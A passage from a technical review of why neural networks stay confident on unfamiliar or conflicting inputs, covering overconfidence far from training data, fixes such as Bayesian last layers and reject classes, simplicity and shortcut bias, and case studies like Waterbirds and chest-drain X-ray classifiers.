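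ACET trains the network to have low confidence on inputs that resemble noise. A photograph of a cow on sand looks much more like a CIFAR-100 photograph than like noise, so there is little reason to expect ACET to lower the network's confidence on it.

Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 45.3 with ACET. For a network trained on handwritten digits, ACET raised the median from 1.5 to about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, but for one trained on CIFAR-100, ACET left it at 9.9. ACET therefore often moves the overconfident region outwards, but the theorem still applies to the networks it trains.

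Pixel values in these enlarged images exceed the allowed maximum. When the researchers clipped the values to the valid range, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still gave over 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images, while the ACET network did so for 3.4%. High confidence far from the training data can therefore occur even when pixel values are valid, although this test used saturated noise that no camera would produce.

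### Scores that have no upper limit

A learned reward function often outputs a raw score, with no softmax to keep it below 1. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks with this kind of output to predict the values of mathematical functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range. The coefficient of determination was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The argument about regions shows only that the output eventually becomes straight, but in these networks it became nearly straight almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

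Xu and colleagues proved that the slope of an infinitely wide two-layer network along any direction settles to a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. If a function with fewer bends counts as simpler, a straight line is the simplest way to continue from the edge of the data. It is also wrong for most curved functions, and the networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

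Suppose a reward network scores a robot on filling a glass that holds 250 millilitres. In its training examples, the score rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the volume goes from 0 to 200 millilitres. If the network extends that line, it gives a litre of water a score of 5, and a robot that maximises the score will keep pouring after the glass overflows. A goal classifier's score can't exceed 1, but if its logit keeps rising with volume, it will still score a litre higher than a full glass. Someone looking at either score couldn't tell that the examples stopped at 200 millilitres.

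Xu and colleagues proved that extrapolation can also succeed. With enough data, the infinitely wide network learns a linear function correctly everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one feature never varied in training or when the features always had the same sign. They point out that spurious correlations break the condition, because training data that shows camels only in deserts lacks some combinations of features. In the small cow and camel model, every training input lies on a single line through the origin, and a cow on sand lies off that line.

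### Uncertain weights and an extra class

One repair replaces the single value of each weight with a range of plausible values. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, do this for an already trained network, and show that for two labels it is enough to treat only the last layer this way. They describe the plausible weights by a bell curve centred on the trained values, which is wide in directions that the training data leave undetermined. If the trained network's score is s and the score's variance under the bell curve is v, the new score is approximately

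z = s / √(1 + πv/8).

Far from the data, multiplying the input by α multiplies s by about α and v by about α², so the ratio levels off. In the one-dimensional example, if the weight of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5, confidence is 70% at x = 2 and 82% at x = 10, and it never exceeds 83%. The theorem guarantees a ceiling below 100%, but that ceiling may be well above 50%. A wider bell curve lowers the ceiling but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

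Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on two CIFAR-10 classes that are hard to tell apart. On noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100, confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, while on photographs of the two classes it fell from 96.3% to 76.4%. With all ten classes, which the theorem does not cover, confidence on images of house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%. For a network trained on the ten handwritten digits, applying the method to only the last layer left confidence on noise scaled up by a large factor at 99.9%, and a version covering every layer lowered it to 55.6%. The researchers had set the width of the bell curve partly by requiring the network to be uncertain on noise images, so the noise tests favour the method more than the tests on real pictures do.

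The formula can also reduce confidence on conflicting inputs. In the small cow and camel model, 1,000 training pictures determine the weights closely along the direction (1, 3) but do not constrain them in the direction at right angles to it. If each weight has a variance of 10 before training, confidence in "camel" for the cow on sand falls from 97.5% to 72%, while confidence on the training pictures stays at about 99%. The label remains "camel" because the formula never changes the sign of the score. This works only because the model still represents the animal and the background as separate numbers. If the earlier layers of a deep network had discarded the information about the animal, accounting for uncertainty about the last layer could not recover it.

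Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class that means "none of these". The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the last layer's features. The extra logit is a weighted sum of the squares of those features, with positive weights, so it outgrows the others as the features become large. In the one-dimensional example, if the logits are 0.5x for "cow", 0 for "camel" and 0.05x² − 3 for the extra class, the extra class has a probability of 99.9% at x = 20. At x = 10, "cow" still has 95%, so the guarantee doesn't cover intermediate distances, where training must reduce the confidence.

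Rashid and colleagues add an extra class whose score includes squared terms, and they train the network to put 300,000 assorted images in that class. They set the threshold of a CIFAR-10 network to accept 95% of familiar images, then report how many unfamiliar images it accepts. When the unfamiliar images were noise multiplied by 10,000, an ordinary network accepted all of them and theirs accepted none. On six less extreme sets, two of which were noise, the average acceptance rate fell from 51.1% to 6.0%. An extra class without the squared terms did equally well on those six sets, at 5.7%, but it accepted an average of 20% of the multiplied noise, with large differences between runs. The squared terms thus deal with inputs that are very far away, while the improvement on more realistic inputs comes from the assorted images and so depends on having examples of what the network should reject.

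### Predictions that return to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often become less confident as inputs become less familiar. They compared predictions with the best constant answer, the one that minimises average training loss if a model must give the same output for every input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it gives each class 10%.

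The researchers used eight datasets and many kinds of changed inputs, including sketches and corrupted images for photo classifiers, patients from other countries for a skin-image network, and reviews by new users for a text classifier. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The easier this was, the closer the networks' predictions tended to be to the best constant answer. The pattern held for three loss functions. One of them trains a network to predict both a number and the uncertainty of that prediction. The predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, which smaller outputs alone would not explain.

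The text result is weaker than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself have moved the predictions towards the constant.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions after training. The features of familiar inputs mostly lie along these directions, while those of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them and shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the bias terms alone produced an output close to the best constant answer.

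In the small cow and camel model, the weights are proportional to (1, 3), so an input of (3, −1) gets a score of zero and a confidence of 50%, even though it is as large as a training picture. Kang and colleagues proved that in deep ReLU networks without bias terms, features outside a narrow set of directions lead to small outputs, but they did not prove that unfamiliar inputs have such features.

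The best constant answer can still be confident. If 90% of the training pictures show cows, it is 90% "cow". A goal classifier trained on equal numbers of successes and failures would return to a 50% probability of success, while one trained on one success for every 99 failures would return to 1%. The proportion of failures in the training set would therefore affect how cautious the classifier is about unfamiliar states.

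Kang and colleagues used this idea to make a network abstain. The reward is +1 for choosing the correct label, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their network predicts the reward for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any one label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that returns to the best constant answer will abstain. On four image datasets, as the images became less familiar, the network abstained more often and its reward advantage over a standard classifier grew.

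That classifier had no option to abstain, so Kang and colleagues' network could easily outperform it. Under these rewards, choosing a label has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the label is more than 80% likely to be correct, and an ordinary classifier could abstain below that threshold. Kang and colleagues also tested a classifier with the best possible threshold, but they calibrated it on the unfamiliar images themselves. Their network performed fairly close to that classifier without being calibrated on those images.

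Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant, and the features grew instead of shrinking. In a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise made the predicted ages higher. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, in which case the noise added more of a feature that the network already used.

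### Different kinds of distance

Hein's theorem and Kang's measurements are consistent because they concern inputs that differ from the training data in different ways. The small cow and camel model, trained to 99% confidence, shows both effects.

| Input | Description | Distance from nearest training picture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | cow on grass | 0 | cow, 99% |
| (10, 30) | the same features, ten times as strong | 28.5 | cow, over 99.99% |
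| (0.1, 0.3) | the same features, ten times as weak | 2.8 | cow, 61% |
| (0, 0) | neither feature | 3.2 | tie, 50% |
| (1, −3) | cow on sand | 2.0 | camel, 97.5% |

The theorem covers inputs like the second, whose features are much stronger than any in the training data. Blur and heavy corruption are more like the third and fourth, because they remove what the network responds to. The cow on sand is closer to the training data than the input with neither feature. Its background is at full strength, so the model is almost as confident as it is on a training picture, and the mechanism that Kang and colleagues describe gives no reason to expect a smaller score for this input.

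As Kang and colleagues would predict, Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was less confident on every set of unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones. Its average confidence on the unfamiliar sets was still between 74% and 80%, perhaps because the pictures shared many features with the training set. Kang and colleagues measured a tendency across whole test sets, which can hold even if the network is very confident on some images. Their measure of unfamiliarity also doesn't distinguish weakened features from recombined ones. They point out that a test set can be easy to tell apart from the training set merely because it contains an unusual share of one kind of familiar example.

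### Transformers and normalisation

Most recent language models are transformers, which usually include layer normalisation, a step that keeps the features at a standard size. Rashid and colleagues note that logits computed after such a step can't grow without limit, so confidence does not tend to 100% in the way the theorem describes, though it can still get very close. For example, if a layer rescales 256 features to an overall length of 16, and the weights for two labels differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between the labels' logits can reach 16, which corresponds to more than 99.9999% confidence.

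*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses fully trained, infinitely wide networks that predict numbers. It proves that a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction over random starting weights within a fixed limit for every input. Without such a layer, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. In experiments with small networks, those without normalisation continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. On proteins larger than any in the training set, the normalised networks explained 50% of the variation in a measure of structure, compared with 31% for the ordinary network.

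Ziomek and colleagues also suggest why Kang and colleagues saw constant predictions even in networks without normalisation. When inputs have very many dimensions, most pairs of training examples are almost at right angles, so the conditions that guarantee runaway growth rarely hold.

A bounded prediction can still be badly wrong. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. The models had to infer each polynomial from examples in the prompt and predict its value at a new point. For straight lines, the average squared error was 0.000009 when the coefficients stayed in the training range, 0.62 when they could be three times as large, and 27 when they could be ten times as large. Ordinary least squares found the lines exactly from the same examples.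 As the true values grew, the transformers' predictions levelled off at fixed limits.

The limits come from normalisation just before the output. Normalisation inside the network is not enough, because residual connections carry unnormalised values past it. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer without the final normalisation. Its predictions had no such limit, but its error at ten times the coefficient range was 36, slightly worse than before. Removing the limit therefore did not make the model extrapolate correctly. They also found that when the new point lay far outside the training range, attention in the first layer concentrated on about two positions in the prompt, so the prediction used little of the available evidence.

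*Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats runaway and constant predictions as two forms of the same failure, with the architecture determining which one occurs where evidence is lacking. It calls the constant more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one. That concern is strongest for networks that output a single number, such as the transformers Naim and colleagues tested. If a classifier falls back on the label frequencies and these are evenly spread, its low confidence is itself a warning. For a system that maximises a learned reward, a middling constant may be safer than a prediction that keeps rising, provided that familiar good outcomes score higher than the constant.

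Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, can influence how a language model answers unfamiliar questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's wrong answers to such questions tend to resemble the responses it learned for unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. If those responses are "I don't know", the model can learn to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions. Like the abstaining classifier, this approach depends on the model processing the new input as unfamiliar, which may not happen when the input combines familiar features in a new way.

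## Experiments on artificial datasets with known features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) designed datasets in which they knew every feature that predicted the label and could recombine those features. Networks trained on these datasets used only the simplest feature, and their scores stayed the same even when all the other features contradicted it. In later experiments that varied how reliable and prominent each feature was, the preference for the simplest feature was often weaker.

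### Counting the pieces of a boundary

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. For a single-number feature, each piece is a cut-off. Their linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one cut-off is enough. Their slab features divide the same range into alternating positive and negative bands, so three bands need two cut-offs, five need four and seven need six.

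The main dataset has inputs of 50 numbers, made from one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. A second dataset combines one five-band feature with 49 seven-band features. A third consists of images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Images in one class always pair a 0 with a car, and those in the other pair a 1 with a truck, so a 0 joined to a truck is a conflicting input, like the cow on sand. Shah and colleagues treat the digit as the simple feature by analogy, without counting pieces.

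### Shuffling one feature at a time

To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replace a feature in each test example with its value from another randomly chosen example. This keeps the feature's usual range of values but removes its link to the label. They then measure how well the network's scores still rank positive examples above negative ones, where 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

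| Dataset | Ranking quality after shuffling the simplest feature | Ranking quality after shuffling all the others |
|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, 49 five-band features | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-band feature, 49 seven-band features | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit joined to vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The first two rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the third covers four standard image networks. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden neurons gave the same result on data with 249 complex features and one simple one.

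The networks could have learned the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy. One image network reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone. Changing the optimiser, the activation function, the regularisation or the size of the starting weights did not reduce the networks' reliance on the simple feature when both features were present.

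Shah and colleagues took a network that already used seven-band features, mixed its weights with random ones in varying proportions, and trained it on data that also contained a linear feature. When at least half of the mixture was random, the trained network used only the linear feature. With no random weights mixed in, it kept using the bands but also began to use the linear feature.

### Why the complex feature loses

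Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The first number in each input is the linear feature, which is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The second is a three-band feature, which is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. The remaining numbers are noise. Training adjusts only the first layer and uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the score for the correct label reaches 1.

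Every example that activates a neuron pushes its weight on the linear feature in the same direction, so this weight grows steadily. For the weight on the three-band feature, the positive examples at +1 push one way and those at −1 push back. These pushes almost cancel, and the remainder is at most proportional to the weight itself, which starts out tiny. By the time the scores approach 1 and almost no error remains, the linear weight is larger than the three-band weight by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs, or about 100 for 10,000 inputs, ignoring logarithmic terms.

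The result holds even if the linear feature separates the labels by a much narrower gap than the three-band feature does. The network can rely on this weaker feature because all the examples push its weight in the same direction, whereas the model in the logistic regression example relied on the background because it was the stronger feature. The proof also covers how the weights change at each step of training, while the theorem by Morwani and colleagues describes only the network that training converges to.

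### A less accurate feature can still win

In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, the linear feature is so close to zero in 10% of the examples that it gives no information about their labels. A rule based on the linear feature can only guess on these examples and will get about half of them right, so its accuracy is at most about 95%. The dataset also has 49 seven-band features, each of which is enough to predict every label correctly. The researchers trained networks of six sizes, choosing the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each. Accuracy on new examples was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and shuffling the linear feature reduced it to about 50%.

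Accuracy on the training examples was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The linear feature can't account for more than about 95%, so the networks must have memorised most of the ambiguous examples, even though any of the other 49 features would have classified them all correctly.

This seems to conflict with the description-length account of Marty and colleagues. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples were ambiguous, and recording their labels takes one bit each, or about 4,000 bits in total. A person could describe the seven-band rule with 50 numbers for its direction and six for its cut-offs, or 560 bits at ten bits per number, so its total description would be much shorter than the linear rule's. However, Marty and colleagues measure description length by how badly a network predicts while it is learning. A network that could only guess for the first 5,000 examples would need 5,000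 bits for them. By that measure, the linear rule could still have the shorter total at 40,000 examples, and a larger dataset might produce a switch.

Ensembles did not improve accuracy when one feature was simpler than the others. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative in half of the examples, so that using it alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten all scored about 75%, because all the members used the linear feature and made the same mistakes. When every feature had five bands, separately trained networks used different ones, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20%. This suggests that disagreement within an ensemble can reveal a conflict between equally simple features, but not between a simple feature and a complex one.

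Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to raise its loss, did not make networks use the complex features either. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with ten five-band features with narrow gaps between bands and ten seven-band features with wide gaps. A boundary using all twenty features could withstand changes of size 0.62, while one using only the five-band features could withstand 0.30. Networks trained against changes of up to 0.25 resisted them by combining several five-band features. Against changes of 0.30 or more, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

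Adversarial training on the joined images raised accuracy on altered inputs from almost zero to at least 98%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the vehicle. Their table contradicts this, because it lists about 50% accuracy after shuffling the vehicle. However, a network that ignores the vehicle should score about 50% when the digit is shuffled, so the column is probably mislabelled.

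### Conflicts that leave the score unchanged

Shuffling the vehicles pairs about half of the digits with the wrong vehicle. The networks' scores had essentially the same distribution on the shuffled images as on ordinary ones. Training could stop once the average loss fell below 0.01, which for cross-entropy corresponds to about 99% confidence in the correct label. A network trained to that point would also be about 99% confident on a 0 joined to a truck, although the training images support the two labels equally well.

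Shah and colleagues argue that a network should be highly confident only when all the predictive features agree. They suggest that simplicity bias may help explain the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues measured. That link is less direct, because the networks were tested on ordinary held-out data, where features may rarely conflict.

Many methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs use the classifier's scores or probabilities. If conflicting images get the same distribution of scores as ordinary ones, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images will also accept about 95% of the conflicting ones. Shah and colleagues also warn that such detectors may fail, but they did not test one.

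Kang and colleagues measured a return to a constant prediction, but this probably would not help here either, though they did not test images of this kind. A 0 joined to a truck still contains an ordinary 0, so the feature that determines the score is at full strength, as with the cow on sand. Replacing the car with a truck should therefore not move the prediction towards 50%, although blurring the digit might.

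How far confidence falls depends on how much the network uses the complex feature. Suppose the digit and the vehicle each add to the score and together give 99% confidence on ordinary images.

| Vehicle's share of the score | Confidence on a conflicting image |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 91% |
| 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% (tie) |

Even a 25% share for the vehicle leaves the network more than 90% confident. A bias much less extreme than the one Shah and colleagues found could therefore still produce overconfident extrapolation.

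### Predictive features and available features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that networks will use a complex feature if the simple one is unreliable enough. Their inputs had 32 binary digits. The first 16 contained the simple feature, which a single weighted sum could extract, and the other 16 contained the complex one, which required at least one hidden layer. The researchers fixed how often the complex feature matched the label at 90% and varied the simple feature's match rate from 50% to 100%.

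When the easy feature was nearly useless, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became more reliable, the network used it more and the hard one less. At 80% reliability, the network relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard one was more reliable. The training set had only 256 examples, and according to Marty and colleagues, a larger set should make the network rely more on the hard feature.

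Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a simple classifier could decode colour almost perfectly from the network's upper layers, but not shape. In some layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode than texture. In each pair, the favoured feature was the one that was easier to decode from an untrained network. Inspecting an untrained network may therefore be a way to predict, with little compute, which shortcut it will learn.

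These image tests measured what the networks represented, which does not always determine their answers. The tests still matter for methods that adjust only a network's last layer, because those methods can use only the information that reaches that layer.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the correct label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated noisy data with two features and varied a feature's availability by scaling its contribution to the input. Because the best possible classifier for such data may use both features, they define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the more available feature minus the best classifier's reliance on it.

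When both features were 90% predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased, and networks with nonlinear activation functions were more biased than linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also use several approximations to derive a condition for very wide two-layer ReLU networks. The network is biased towards the more available feature if that feature has a higher value of aμ than the other, where a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance from the boundary to the feature's average value for each label, in standard deviations. μ is 1.28 for a feature that is 90% predictive, 1.04 for one that is 85% predictive, and 0.25 for one that is 60% predictive. For the network to prefer it to the 90% feature, the 85% feature would therefore need to be amplified more than 1.24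 times as much, and the 60% feature more than about 5.1 times as much. The condition does not give the size of the bias.

Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, whereas the earlier logistic regression example was strongly biased. The results differ because the cow and camel features in that example never disagreed, while Hermann and colleagues' features often did, which lets a linear model correct its weights if it trains long enough. A bias can still appear early in training. When Fazla and Hashemi trained a linear model on generated data, its behaviour on examples where the features disagreed changed where their inequality predicted it would.

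In images, a feature can become more available by covering more pixels. Hermann and colleagues generated pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, then trained an 18-layer network on them. When both colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards one shape grew as that shape became larger relative to the other. At an availability ratio of four, the network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive.

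### When the better optimiser depends on the data

Shah and colleagues found the same bias with three common optimisers, but Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, changes the order in which some networks learn features. DeepSeek used Muon to train its language model DeepSeek-V4. Each update to a layer's weights combines several directions of different strengths. Ordinary gradient descent moves farthest in the strongest direction, while Muon makes the strengths approximately equal before each step.

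Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe how gradient descent and a simplified version of Muon train a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, taking a time proportional to 1/s for a pattern of strength s. Simplified Muon learns all the patterns at the same speed and finishes each in a time proportional to √s, so it finishes the weakest first. For patterns of strength 9 and 1, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weaker one, while simplified Muon takes three times as long to learn the stronger one.

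They then trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position indicated the label. The digit's shape was the intended feature and the pixel was the spurious one. For the conflicting inputs, they placed the pixel in the position for a different digit. Predictions from the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, matched the shape more often than the pixel. Predictions from the network trained with Muon matched the pixel more often. The SGD result held over a run ten times as long.

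Networks trained with SGD reached higher accuracy on digits without the extra pixel than those trained with Muon when the pixel in the training images was dim, but Muon did better when it was bright. Dragutinović and colleagues explain that SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which helps when that feature is the intended one, while Muon learns both together, which helps when the spurious feature is stronger. They tested each network on images without the pixel throughout training and compared the highest accuracies. A designer who did not know about the pixel would have no such images and so could not use them to choose when to stop training.

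The SGD result also conflicts with the idea that a network will learn whichever feature needs the fewest boundary pieces. Checking one pixel takes a single cut-off, while recognising a handwritten digit's shape takes a more complex rule. SGD still favoured the shape, perhaps because a digit covers many pixels. The experiment measured accuracy but not confidence, so it does not show whether either network made low-confidence predictions on the conflicting images.

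Dragutinović and colleagues also found a case in which learning features one at a time helped a network generalise. They trained small transformers to continue sequences that moved around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The SGD-trained model continued sequences with a step of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as those with a step of 2. The Muon-trained model did poorly on the −2 sequences.

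### Blocking the digit detectors

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the digit-and-vehicle experiment with a four-layer fully connected network. After ordinary training, swapping the digits gave an error rate of nearly 100%, while swapping the vehicles had no effect. Training with Muon did not make the network use the vehicle either.

The network did use the vehicle when training blocked the simplest features. The method trains a series of networks on the same data. After each round, it records the three input directions that each weight matrix amplifies most and prevents later networks from using them. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer looked like templates for the digits 0 and 1. In later rounds, exchanging the vehicles raised the error rate above 70%, which shows that the networks relied heavily on the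 vehicle. Their error on ordinary test images also rose, because the remaining features were harder to learn.

The experiment therefore confirms that networks trained in the ordinary way don't use the vehicle, and shows that the same kind of network can. The evidence about what the networks represent internally is weaker. A classifier trained on the middle layers told cars from trucks with 65% accuracy for early rounds and 69% for late ones, but the late figure had an uncertainty of about 4 points. The method also did little for larger image networks. Ensembles built with it scored 30.4% on an out-of-distribution test, compared with 29.8% for ordinary ensembles.

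Muon helped with the bright pixel but not with the vehicle, possibly because it can only strengthen directions already present in an update. A digit's shape and a bright pixel both produce a consistent push from the start. A photograph of a vehicle may behave more like a slab feature, whose pushes mostly cancel until the network has learned some intermediate features.

### From designed features to photographs

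If a network trained on ordinary photographs ignores an animal's shape, the shape may have been less predictive than the background, or the dataset may have been too small to learn it from. Shah and colleagues could rule out both explanations because they set each feature's accuracy and checked that networks could learn the complex features alone. Their datasets can't show how often real data contain such a sharp contrast between simple and complex features, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. Their networks also mostly started from random weights, whereas pretraining could make complex features more available.

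Simplicity is harder to measure in photographs because researchers can't count the straight pieces in a boundary that depends on a cow's shape. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measure how sharply a trained network's output bends along straight lines between examples in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*. They fit a polynomial to the output along each line and count the function as simpler if the high-degree terms are small. In their tests, this measure tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than several alternatives did. But it requires a trained network, so researchers can't use it to predict whether the animal or the background will be easier to learn.

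Availability is difficult to isolate too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that increasing a shortcut's correlation with the label raised its measured availability, although the two are meant to be separate properties. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned after another.

Hermann and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by changing the backgrounds in pictures of birds. The type of bird matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than the best possible classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on those pictures.

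## Studies of natural images and text

Researchers don't control how simple each feature is in photographs, but they can sort the pictures by whether the features agree. The Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, combines photographed birds with photographed backgrounds of land or water. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *SAGE* (2026) lists the number of training pictures of each kind.

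| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background would label 95% of these pictures correctly. Group-wise testing measures accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of label and background, and the lowest of the four is the worst-group accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network until it labelled every training picture correctly. On new pictures with the same mix of groups, it was right 97.3% of the time overall but only 60.0% of the time in the worst group. Such failures are hard to see in the overall figure because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the pictures, so a 40% error rate among them lowers overall accuracy by just half a percentage point.

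Two other datasets gave similar results. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that the classifier must label as entailment, contradiction or neither.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
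| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

When the researchers stopped training early, the Waterbirds network's average accuracy was still 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. It also mislabelled 93% of the worst group's training pictures. This fits Fazla and Hashemi's inequality, which implies that the network learns the background first. With longer training, the network fitted all the exceptions, but it must have partly memorised them, since it still mislabelled 40% of new pictures in the worst group.

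Sagawa and colleagues did better with an objective that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. Combined with early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. The method needs a group label for every training picture, so the designers must already suspect the background. It also needs some conflicting pictures. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several repair methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* and found it hard to choose reliably between the repaired models when the validation data contained few such pictures.

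### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A drain means a doctor has already diagnosed the condition, so a classifier that relies on drains will do well on treated patients but may miss untreated ones, whose lives are in danger.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains throughout the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

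The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The network's positive pneumothorax predictions were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there wasn't.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected this gap because drains were common in the data and easy to see, and the labels on X-rays with drains were more reliable. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that the network responded to the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence by showing that pneumothorax classifiers assigned the disease a higher probability when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

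In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) measured how well a classifier's predicted probabilities of pneumothorax matched the truth. In their training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a chest drain, as did 25% of those without one. On test images where drains gave no information about the disease, the classifier overestimated the probability of pneumothorax for patients with drains and underestimated it for those without.

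Kina and Petersen explain this by prevalence, the share of patients in a group who have the disease. If the training set has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, 75% of patients with drains are sick, compared with 25% of those without. A calibrated classifier should start from these figures and adjust them according to how the lungs look. Suppose it gives a patient without a drain a 40% probability of pneumothorax. If the prevalence in that group were 50% instead of 25%, the same evidence from the lungs would justify a probability of 67%.

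They then tested a network on images where drain and disease conflicted. Its AUC was 0.23, so it usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. Where drain and disease agreed, its AUC was 0.995. Adjusting the scores in each group to a common prevalence brought both figures to 0.73, so the network had kept some information about the lungs. The test set had only 100 images, and the adjustment requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

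An ideal classifier would show much the same pattern, so simplicity bias isn't needed to explain the failure. Suppose the lungs alone allow an AUC of 0.73, and their evidence follows a bell curve and is independent of the drain. A classifier that combined both sources of evidence correctly for the training data would have an AUC of about 0.99 where they agree and 0.12 where they conflict. This failure also wouldn't be overconfident extrapolation in the strict sense, because the training data would justify the classifier's confidence, even though that confidence would be wrong for later patients.

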